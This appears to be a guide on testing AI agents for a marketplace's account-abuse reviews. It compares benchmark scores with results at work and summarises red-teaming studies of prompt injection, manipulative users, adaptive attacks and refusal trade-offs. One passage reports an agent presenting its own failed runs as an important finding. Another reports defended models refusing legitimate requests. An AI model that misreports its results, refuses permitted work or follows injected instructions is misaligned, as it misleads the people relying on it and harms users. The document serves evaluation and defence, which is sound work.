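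Jain and Sandhu used only simulated users, so people might cause difficulties that their study didn't capture. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the customer for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated users. People misunderstood the agent, gave ambiguous answers or followed only some of its requests. It isn't clear how often real customers would do the same. The participants were acting out someone else's problem, so they may have been more careless than a customer whose own money was at stake. But they also had written instructions with the relevant details, which a real customer wouldn't have.

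Each study had people talk to only one agent, so neither shows whether simulated users rank agents correctly. A test might overstate every agent's success rate by 10 points and still identify the best one. The agents are also old (GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and GPT-5.2 from 2025), and newer ones may handle short or unclear messages better. Jain and Sandhu's results suggest that the choice of simulated user still matters with a newer agent, but they don't show whether the gap between simulated and real users has narrowed.

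Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare many agents, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people. For the marketplace, that would mean eliminating the weaker agents with simulated users, then testing the last two or three on the same set of conversations with people who write like its users. The marketplace should compare the results by group as well as overall. If a vendor quotes a score from a test with simulated users, the marketplace should ask which model played the customer, because changing that model alone moved GPT-5.5's score by 15 points.

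## Compare scores with results from real work

Even when real people play the customers in a test, nobody's flight or refund depends on the result. Comparing agents' benchmark scores with their results in real work is a more direct way to check whether the scores predict performance. Researchers and companies have tried this for programming, research, customer service and freight audits. Some asked people whether they would have accepted an agent's work, while others checked what an agent did with live cases.

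Tests that only imitate a job are weaker evidence. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes a task in which the agent acts as an account manager at a medical equipment company and prepares a quote for a client. The agent receives the client's request and a price spreadsheet. A real account manager might first have to find out which prices are current and what a colleague has already promised the client. An agent can do well on such self-contained tasks without being able to take over the job.

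### Does the level of performance carry over?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared benchmark results with the judgments of software maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts (*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). In the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a fix counts as successful if it passes a set of automated tests. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. On average, the share they would accept was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score.

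Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so METR also had them review human-written changes and adjusted for how often they rejected those. The adjusted result was still about half.

The maintainers had a higher standard than passing the tests. They reviewed the same code that the tests were run on, so harder cases or different users can't explain the gap. They rejected some changes because the code was poorly written, some because it broke other parts of the program, and some because it didn't fix the bug.

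Unlike human developers, these agents couldn't read the maintainer's comments and try again after a rejection, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different now. METR also found weaker evidence that agents had improved more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the benchmark's.

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), had similar results. Agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large software projects. METR scored their code with the original developers' tests, then judged by hand whether a project could accept it without substantial extra work. The agents often wrote code that worked but wasn't ready to use, for example because it included too few tests or broke the project's formatting rules.

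METR suggested that this might help explain a puzzling result from its randomised trial of AI tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models of the time, could complete about half of the test tasks that take a person an hour. Many of the tasks in the trial were about that long, but developers worked more slowly with AI. The trial shows that a good test score doesn't guarantee that a tool will save time, but it tested people working with AI, so it can't show how well an agent would have done alone.

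Automated tests can also be stricter than the work requires. OpenAI explains in *Separating signal from noise* that developers write many of these tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well.

In customer service, one company's test came much closer to the live result. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers customers' questions using help articles and business rules. It has less freedom than most agents. A language model works out what the customer wants, ordinary software finds the relevant articles and rules, and the model then decides whether to answer, ask a question or hand the customer to a person.

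Wu and colleagues tested versions of this agent on 200 conversations kept sealed during development. The basic version got 86.5% of the conversations right, and two improved versions got 88.5% and 90.5%. After the launch, the agent handled 89.52% of reviewed live conversations correctly. The company's older system scored 79.00% on a sample of the same size.

The live score was slightly better than two of the three test scores. But the close match is partly luck, since chance could easily move a score on 200 conversations by four or five points. The test and the live review may also have counted success somewhat differently. The comparison with the older system is weaker still, because the company didn't assign conversations at random, so the older system may have received harder questions. Wu and colleagues were also reporting on their own product.

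When Wu and colleagues changed the language model from Qwen3.5-27B to GPT-4o, the share of questions matched to the right article changed by less than a percentage point. Retraining the component that ranks the articles raised the share of questions for which it put the right article first from 69.4% to 79.2%, but the agent's accuracy over whole conversations rose by only two points. A vendor's score for one component may therefore be a poor guide to how the complete agent performs.

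### Does the ranking carry over?

The research group Epoch AI has tested agents on its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch then graded the work against a list of what it would require from an employee.

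*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead in October, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, but on the staff tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

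Someone choosing between these two models by the index would have had no reason to prefer either. However, the 17-point gap may not hold elsewhere. With only 11 tasks, very different results on two of them could produce a gap that large. Epoch also chose the tasks and graded the work itself, and others may judge a research article or a graphic by different standards.

Larger differences between models did carry over to real work. In October, the leading models available only through their developers did better than open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined tasks. Similarly, in tests on new tasks, rankings of very different agents were much more stable than rankings of similar ones.

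Epoch's average also excludes a basic chart-making task. Hong and colleagues removed it because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that agents can already do well makes the test more useful for tracking progress, but the average then understates how much of Epoch's work agents can do.

At SF Express, a large delivery company, the system that scored higher on a test did worse on production cases. The company's auditors approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged shipments. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus, working from a short prompt, with a program that applies fixed rules drawn from the auditors' past work. On a test of 139 cases, the model got 82.7% right and the program 74.1%. On 993 production cases, the model got only 43.8% right and the program 79.6%.

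Anyone relying on the small test would have chosen the wrong system. Zha and colleagues had used the 993 cases to improve the program, which gave it an advantage, but it also scored 77.3% on 1,462 cases they had held back. The right decision is approval in about three quarters of the production cases, and the model rejected too many, which probably explains much of its low score. Giving it the full set of rules raised its score to 69.8%, which was still worse than approving every appeal.

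Zha and colleagues also tried a common compromise, in which the program decides the clear cases and a model decides some of the others, which the program would otherwise approve by default. The table shows how often each approach was right.

| Cases | Approve everything | Program alone | Program and model | Share sent to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 993 used to improve the program | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 13.3% |
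| 1,462 held back | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% | 15.6% |
| 894 from a recent week | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% | 19.7% |

Adding the model lowered accuracy on all three sets, most of all on the newest cases. On the last two sets, the combined system was right less often than a system that approved everything. Approving everything would defeat the purpose of the audit because no bad appeal would ever fail. An accuracy of 75% therefore means little when three quarters of the cases have the same answer.

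Zha and colleagues attribute the whole loss to good appeals that the model wrongly rejected. These mistakes rose sharply on the held-out cases, from 59 to 140. On the newest cases they rose by only 10, while total wrong decisions rose by about 38, so other kinds of mistakes must have increased too.

This experiment used recorded cases, so the model's decisions didn't affect anyone. Auditors continued to review every case as usual, and the model was scored against their decisions. If an auditor made a mistake and the model didn't, the model's decision counted as wrong. The model was Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models may do better.

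### Why results at work differ from scores

One common cause is missing context. Zha and colleagues found that SF Express's auditors relied on conventions that no document described. For example, the audit system shows a shipment's current liability code, which a reviewer may have just changed, instead of the original code. A reviewer's comment that begins with "C:" means the reviewer is reassigning liability, which amounts to approving the appeal. Misreading the codes cut accuracy from 90% to 70% in one round of development. Accuracy recovered after the team added a rule to go by the words describing what the reviewer did.

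Extracting rules from past cases in a single pass wasn't enough to uncover these conventions. Five language models averaged 69.2% with the first set of extracted rules and 70.3% with no rules. Zha and colleagues found the conventions only by studying mistakes over several rounds. SOP-Bench, by contrast, leaves out most unwritten knowledge of this kind.

The second cause is that people at work apply standards that a grader doesn't check. When Epoch asked for a graphic in its usual style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer produced a simple one. A program could easily check whether both contained the right numbers, but would have trouble judging which one readers would understand.

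Some of these problems are hard even for a person to spot. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher describes an article by Claude Opus 4.5 that looked fine but had so many problems with style and accuracy that rewriting it from scratch seemed easier.

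The marketplace's reviewers could face a similar problem. Suppose its agent correctly decides to close an account but doesn't record which linked accounts it found. The benchmark would count this as a success, but a reviewer answering the user's appeal would have to investigate the account again.

Other staff can also make an agent more or less useful than its score suggests. A colleague can answer an agent's question or point out a mistake before it matters, as maintainers do when they comment on a proposed change. An agent that stops to ask might therefore do well in an office but fail a test that allows one attempt with no help. However, helping the agent takes up the colleague's time, which the test score doesn't include.

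Finally, the cases change as companies introduce new products and rules and people find new ways to cheat. At SF Express, adding the model did the most harm on the newest cases. A benchmark built last year can't include this year's cases, so its score may become less informative even if the agent stays the same.

### What companies with working agents rely on

Many companies that use agents don't judge them by benchmarks. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 respondents whose agents were in use or in a pilot. The systems came from 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services.

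Of the teams interviewed, 75% used no formal benchmark. Few existing benchmarks suited their work, and making a new one was difficult. These teams relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions of a system. When users are assigned at random, an A/B test can show which version works better on live cases. In the survey, people were the main evaluators for 74% of the deployed agents.

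These findings don't show that benchmark scores are useless, because a team that has never used a benchmark can't tell whether its scores would have predicted the agent's results. The sample is also unrepresentative. Pan and colleagues looked for agents that had reached real users, so companies that had tried an agent and given up would mostly be missing. They searched partly through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. Companies also tend to keep data about their agents private, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare test scores with live results.

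According to the interviews, engineers who choose a model without a benchmark generally try the most powerful ones they can get and keep the one that works best on their own task. Some found a newer model no better because they had designed their prompts and checks around the old one's behaviour. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones because an upgrade could break its workflow.

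Companies also make the agent's job easier. In the survey, 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About half were mainly for the company's own employees, and some teams said they had started there because mistakes were less serious there and staff could monitor the agents. When an agent served customers, an expert usually made the final decision. An agent that does well under these conditions might do much worse on its own, so a buyer who hears about another company's success should ask how much of the work people still do.

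### How much time the marketplace would save

The marketplace might also start by having staff check all of the agent's work. Whether this saves time depends on how many of the agent's reviews staff can use unchanged.

Suppose that a full review takes a member of staff 12 minutes and checking one of the agent's reviews takes four. If the agent's review isn't good enough, the member of staff starts again and does a full one. If *u* is the share of the agent's reviews that staff can use without changes, then:

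average minutes per account = 4 + (1 − *u*) × 12

After correcting for grading errors, the marketplace estimated that its agent succeeds on about 90% of test tasks. Staff might be able to use all of the successful reviews, or they might reject half of them, as the maintainers did with code that had passed its tests. If they rejected half, about 45% of the test tasks would produce a usable review.

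| Share of reviews that staff can use | Minutes per account | Hours a month for 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 12 | 4,000 |
| 90% | 5.2 | 1,733 |
| 45% | 10.6 | 3,533 |
| 33% | 12 | 4,000 |

The agent would save about 2,270 hours a month in the first case but only about 470 in the second. If staff could use less than a third of its reviews, they would finish sooner without it.

A 50% rejection rate is probably too pessimistic for this job, because a decision about an account is much simpler than a change to a large program, and the customer-service agent did about as well with live customers as in its test. But the formula assumes that staff notice every bad review. If they start approving the agent's work without reading it properly, the marketplace will save more time but let more mistakes through.

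## Test the agent against people who want the wrong decision

The marketplace's 200 test tasks existed before anyone chose the agent, and nobody wrote them to exploit its weaknesses. Some of the people the agent will judge have good reason to look for those weaknesses. Fraudsters, claimants and sellers decide what to submit and can change it after seeing how the agent responds.

An ordinary success rate doesn't show how well an agent handles people who want the wrong decision. If an agent always fails the same 3% of cases, someone who discovers what those cases have in common can submit only that kind, and the agent will get every one wrong. The consistent errors that staff can plan around are also the easiest for abusers to exploit. An agent that copes well with typos and broken tools may still do badly against abusers, because they can adjust to what it does.

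The pressure can come from a user who argues for an outcome that the rules forbid, or from instructions hidden in a document or web page that the agent reads (indirect prompt injection). It can also come from people who have learned a procedure's thresholds and stay just inside them. A good result against one of these is weak evidence of a good result against the others. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly through chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in other content.

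### Users who argue for a forbidden outcome

The airline customers in τ-bench who ask for something forbidden don't plan how to get it. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) turned 20 of these tasks into a security test called τ-break. They ran each task four times and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the forbidden action.

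When GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, a customer who simply asked for the forbidden action got it in 42.5% of runs. A customer with a plan for manipulating the agent got it in 70.0% of runs. Over four runs of each task, the customer with a plan succeeded at least once on 85.0% of the tasks.

The results were different on 30 retail tasks, where the rule was to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. GPT-4o never broke this rule with the plain customer. With the manipulative one, it broke the rule in only 2.5% of runs, while Qwen2.5 70B broke it in 31.7%. Reminding the agents of the relevant rules before each reply made a single attack less likely to succeed, but attackers given four tries still succeeded on more than 80% of tasks on average.

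Those models date from 2024 or soon after, and 20 airline tasks is a small sample. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In its 17 retail scenarios, a simulated customer wants something the agent's policy explicitly prohibits. The customer never sees the policy and has to infer from the agent's replies what it will accept.

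Each scenario also has at least one honest counterpart. In one scenario, the attacker wants a refund sent to an outside email address as a new gift card, without the required approval. The matching honest customer wants a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent has to tell these requests apart, because refusing both would be wrong.

The six agents failed 28% to 48% of the adversarial tasks, averaging 39%. When the simulated customer had the same goal but no prepared story or tactics, the average was 20%. The average rose to 56% when the conversation began with an unrelated honest request, so a test that always opens with the forbidden request may make an agent look safer than it is. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested two agents with the full policy repeated just before the attack, and it helped neither.

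These figures aren't directly comparable with τ-break's. In TACT-Bench, an agent also fails if it refuses the forbidden request but leaves legitimate work undone, so 39% is not the share of attackers who got what they wanted. The 153 adversarial tasks in the main version are just the 17 scenarios repeated with different names and records.

### Hostile text in what the agent reads

The marketplace's agent will read users' websites and complaints, and any of these could contain text intended to influence it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of this problem, a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. Each participant controlled one piece of content that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and tried to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, the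 participant also had to keep any sign of the action out of the agent's final reply.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although few attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found one in all 37.

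The chance that a real attack succeeds could be higher or lower than 0.5%. Participants varied widely in skill, and a few of them had a disproportionate influence on the results. They could also try an attack several times before asking for a verdict, and the attempts they never submitted count as failures, which lowers the rate. But they knew more than most attackers would, because they could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for.

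The rates are more useful for comparing models, because most models faced a similar number of people and their ranking stayed fairly stable during the competition. That ranking had little to do with general ability. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on those questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. A buyer therefore can't assume that the agent with the best benchmark scores will be the hardest to manipulate.

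Dziemian and colleagues later reran a selection of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had worked against Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while attacks that had worked only on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. Participants also reused successful attacks, and one group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. If one person finds a method that works on the marketplace's agent, others may soon use it too.

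### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Many security benchmarks test every agent with the same attacks in the same words. An adaptive attacker instead revises the attack based on how the agent reacts. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. They first used unaltered hostile text, collected mostly from real websites. If that failed, a program revised the text and tried again, up to a total of 64 attempts per task.

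| Agent | Fixed attack | After adaptation | After adaptation, where the attacker wanted to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

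The fixed attacks made every agent look safe and poorly predicted which was safest. Kimi K2 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 against the fixed attacks but far worse against adaptive ones. Across the seven agents, the rank correlation between fixed-attack and adaptive-attack results is only about 0.33.

Having 64 attempts instead of one explains some of the increase, but not all of it. If each of 64 attempts against Kimi K2 had an independent 0.59% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed on less than a third of tasks, but Chen and colleagues measured 95%. Their program was also told after each failure which parts of its goal it had missed. A real attacker might not get such detailed feedback, so 95% isn't a forecast for ordinary use either.

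A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of security, partly because developers can train a model to resist known attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, gives an example. A 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they hadn't used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

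A list may also test for the wrong result. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attacks that make an agent abandon its task from those that change something important but leave most of a normal answer intact. For example, an agent asked to announce a 10 a.m. workshop might write a normal announcement that says 11 a.m. Against one model trained to resist hidden instructions, the obvious kind of attack succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the subtle kind on 36.7%. The marketplace should care most about the subtle kind, because a normal-looking review that clears an abusive account would attract much less attention than a reply full of nonsense.

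### People who learn where the thresholds lie

People can also get the wrong decision without deceiving the agent. Suppose the marketplace's SOP requires a closer check of any account that refers ten new customers in a week. Some abusers will work this out and stop at nine. The agent would follow the SOP correctly each time it let them through, so a benchmark built from that SOP would count those decisions as successes. The agent could keep scoring 97% while the marketplace paid more and more rewards to abusers.

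Honest users have little reason to adjust their behaviour to the threshold, so mainly the abusive accounts change. They start to look like honest ones, and the number of referrals becomes a less useful sign of abuse. Lowering the threshold to eight would catch some of them, but it would also send more honest users for a closer check, and the abusers could adjust again.

There is little direct evidence on how people adapt to an AI agent's thresholds. The closest comes from Nakash and colleagues, whose simulated attacker included a component that analyzed the airline's policy and extracted the relevant rules. Attacks succeeded 70.0% of the time with this component and 55.0% without it. In TACT-Bench, attackers caused many failures without ever seeing the policy, so keeping a procedure secret gives only partial protection.

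The marketplace could test for this by giving the SOP to experienced fraud reviewers and asking them to invent accounts that are clearly abusive but might pass its checks. The test should count each of these accounts as abusive, even if the SOP would clear it. If the agent follows the SOP exactly and still misses many of them, the marketplace needs a better SOP, and replacing the agent won't help.

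### When nobody finds a successful attack

Recent models are harder to attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

If none of *n* independent attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, which is 2.3% for 129 attacks. This limit applies only to more attacks of the same kind, and a real attacker can try something else.

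Fernando Irarrázaval ran a less formal test by inviting the public to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. Willison (2026), a software developer, took this as a sign that AI companies' training against such attacks is working, but still advised against using an agent wherever a successful attack could do irreversible damage. In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) points out that an attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

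The same model can be very safe in one setting and much less safe in another. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If a vendor says nobody broke its agent, the marketplace should ask who tried, for how long, and whether the agent had the tools and documents it would have at work.

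### How retries add up

If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%. The marketplace has about 400 abusive accounts a month (2% of 20,000). The table assumes that each account belongs to a different person and that each person uses every available try.

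| Tries per person | Chance that a person succeeds | Abusive accounts wrongly cleared each month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 38 |
| 200 | 63% | 253 |

Real tries are rarely independent. Some cases resist an attack however often someone repeats it, which makes the formula too pessimistic. CAISI repeated attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, although independent tries would have brought it to almost 100%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures for strong attacks on that model. One try succeeded 4.7% of the time and 100 tries succeeded 63% of the time, where the formula would predict 99%. (The same model's rate in the public competition was 0.5%, so even the starting figure depends heavily on the quality of the attacks.)

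When attackers learn from each failure, the formula can instead greatly underestimate how often they succeed. The adaptive attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded about three times as often as 64 independent tries would have. The true figure for the marketplace could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

Limiting retries helps in either case. If the marketplace allowed five tries per person, about 10 abusive accounts would get through each month instead of 253, going by the table. But the limit has to apply to people, not accounts, and many people commit referral abuse by opening fake accounts. Tying the limit to a verified identity or bank account would make it harder to avoid. Even then, if 200 people try once each, there is the same 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and that person can tell the others how.

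The marketplace could also slow attackers down by saying less about why it made a decision, but honest users need to know the reason in order to appeal.

### Refusing honest users

An agent that refuses every request can't be talked into a forbidden one, so its attack success rate is zero, but it is also useless. Agents that refuse some legitimate requests are common, and a buyer who sees only the attack success rate won't notice the problem.

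Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two errors in a measure called paired selective trustworthiness (PST). For each adversarial task *s*, *r*ₛ is 1 if the agent explicitly refuses the forbidden request and handles the rest of the task correctly, and 0 otherwise. The share of matched honest tasks that the agent completes is *c*ₛ. With *N* adversarial tasks:

PST = (1 ÷ *N*) × Σₛ *r*ₛ × *c*ₛ

Suppose an agent correctly handles 80 of 100 attacks. If it also completes all the honest counterparts for 40 of those 80 attacks, but none for the other 40, its PST is 40%. An agent that refuses everyone has a PST of zero because it completes none of the honest counterparts.

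Which defence looked better depended on the measure. One defence used a second language model to review each change before the agent made it, and cut the average failure rate from 39% to 30%. The other used ordinary program code to check each change against the rules, and cut it to 31%. But the code check raised PST for all six agents, by nearly 9 points on average, while the model review raised it by an average of only 2 points and lowered it for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

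Training can cause the same problem. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to ignore hidden instructions sometimes also ignored legitimate ones. In one case, a user asked an agent to change a password from start to finish. The original model looked up the verification code and completed the change, but the specially trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. On one benchmark, an existing training method and the new one in *RAISED* both cut attack success from 39.5% to about 1%. The existing method made the agent 7 points worse at ordinary tasks, and the new one made it 1 point worse. The attacks in this test didn't adapt to the defense, so attackers who do adapt may succeed more often.

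Programs that screen documents for hostile text have the same trade-off. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as a screener, it caught nearly all the attacks but flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% of harmless pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks. A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction while working, the same model had flagged that instruction when asked only to look for attacks.

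At the marketplace, innocent accounts outnumber abusive ones 49 to 1. A defence that stops a few more abusers could also mistreat an extra 1% of innocent users, or about 196 people a month. The marketplace therefore needs to know both how many abusers a defence stops and how many innocent users it mistreats before choosing it.

### What to specify before the test

A figure such as "attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time" is hard to use without four other details. The marketplace should settle these before the test begins, and ask for them from any vendor that quotes such a figure.

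1. **What the attackers know.** They might have the SOP, the agent's instructions, its past decisions or none of these. Since procedures tend to leak, at least some testers should have the SOP. They should also be free to revise their attacks after seeing the agent's replies.
2. **How many tries they get.** The report should give the success rate after one try and after the largest number that a determined person could make at work. It should also say whether testers could share what they learned.
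3. **Which harms count.** Wrongly clearing an account is less serious than revealing another user's address. CAISI recommends reporting results for each kind of harm as well as the average, and the difference can be large. Adaptive attacks got a wrong answer out of Claude Sonnet 5 on 41% of the tasks where that was the goal, but got it to change something on only 8%.
4. **Which honest cases match the attacks.** Each abusive account should have an innocent counterpart that looks similar, such as a family of four at one address beside one person with four fake accounts. The agent should face both, with the same instructions and defences.

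A useful result for the marketplace might read as follows. Six fraud reviewers who had the SOP made up to five attempts to get each of 100 abusive accounts cleared, revising their approach after each reply. The agent cleared 12 of the accounts and never revealed another user's details. It also took action against 3 of 100 matching innocent accounts.

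## Decide which enforcement and compliance decisions an agent may take

Customers can stop using a shopping assistant that keeps giving bad advice, but people whose accounts a marketplace reviews can't opt out of the agent that reviews them. They didn't choose the agent, and when it wrongly accuses one of them, that person suffers most of the harm while the marketplace saves on staff. The marketplace should tell anyone who loses money or an account this way the reason, and give them a fair chance to challenge the decision.

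The task success rate treats every mistake alike, so the marketplace has to decide for itself how often each kind of mistake may happen.

### Setting a limit for each action

The marketplace should set its limits before it tests the agent. A team that wants to launch an agent and has seen it flag 1% of innocent users will be tempted to decide that 1% is acceptable. Someone outside that team should approve the limits.

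The most important limit is on the false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that the agent wrongly flags. For each action, the marketplace lists who suffers from each kind of mistake and whether it can undo the damage. It then decides how many innocent users a month it could justify treating this way. About 19,600 of the 20,000 accounts it reviews each month are innocent, so:

highest false positive rate = most innocent users it will accept acting against each month ÷ 19,600

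| Action | Harm to an innocent user | Harm if an abuser escapes it | Can the marketplace undo it? | Most innocent users a month | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | Worry, and an unfair mark on the record | The abuse continues for a while | Yes | 98 | 0.5% |
| Hold a reward for a week | Late payment | The marketplace pays before it can check | Yes | 49 | 0.25% |
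| Cancel a reward | Loss of money the user earned | The marketplace loses the reward | Yes, if someone finds the mistake | 10 | 0.05% |
| Close the account | Loss of sales, open orders and customers | The account keeps collecting rewards | Only partly | 2 | 0.01% |

Another company could reasonably choose different limits, but they should fall steeply as the harm grows and becomes harder to undo. The process should also meet them for each group of users separately.

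An agent that judged 97% of real accounts correctly would exceed every limit in the table. It would make 600 mistakes a month, and even if it misjudged all 400 abusive accounts, the other 200 mistakes would be about innocent users. That is a false positive rate of about 1%, twice the limit for the mildest action.

The limits apply to the whole process, including any staff who approve the agent's decisions, because wrongly losing an account harms the user no matter who made the mistake. Proving that a process meets the limit for account closures would take tens of thousands of test cases involving innocent users. Few companies could run that many, so most need other protections for the most serious actions.

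### What public evidence exists

Published research gives little help in judging whether an agent could meet such limits. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviews 49 sources on using language models against fraud, scams and harmful content, but these include benchmarks, surveys and attack studies as well as working systems.

Eighteen of the sources deal with fraud. Most report accuracy on stored cases, and only three include any evidence from reviewers, investigations or users. None clearly states how long each decision takes or what it costs, and none tests whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

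The 14 sources on content moderation are somewhat better, with four reporting on efficiency or cost. In one test on live video streams, a small model trained from a larger one cut views of unwanted streams by 6% to 8%. But Gabani searched for studies of appeals against decisions that language models helped to make, and found none on how such appeals should work or how they end.

These gaps don't show that the systems work badly. Companies withhold details that fraudsters could use, and Gabani looked harder for production evidence on moderation than on fraud. The review also covers work only up to May 2026, and a quick check in July found newer work on confidence and response times.

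Gabani proposes that anyone claiming a system is ready should answer at least five questions:

1. How quickly must it decide, and how many cases will reach the language model?
2. What does each decision cost?
3. Which outputs trigger an action automatically, and which go to a person?
4. Do its explanations match the evidence it used?
5. How does it respond to attacks?

One of the most detailed systems in the review investigated 500 cases of credit-card fraud, but its developers published no answer to the first three questions or the fifth. The questions leave out most of the effect on people, which Gabani thinks companies should report separately. For the marketplace, that would include the number of innocent users in each row of its table.

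Some developers of compliance systems don't propose letting the systems decide alone. In *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML*, Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang (2026) tested anti-money-laundering software on synthetic transactions. They use automated quality checks to choose which version to release, but these checks don't replace human investigators.

### A system that acts on hijacked business accounts

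Meta lets a system make enforcement decisions about advertising accounts. Criminals sometimes take over a business's account and use it to run fraudulent ads. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looks for these compromised accounts. Meta has to distinguish them from accounts whose real owners run bad ads, because a compromised account must be recovered and its owner notified, while an abusive owner gets a penalty.

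The system separates collecting evidence from making the decision:

1. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash works through a checklist that experts wrote. It can take up to 25 steps and look up such things as the age of a website, payment patterns and who created an ad.
2. It labels each check suspicious, normal or inconclusive, and records related facts.
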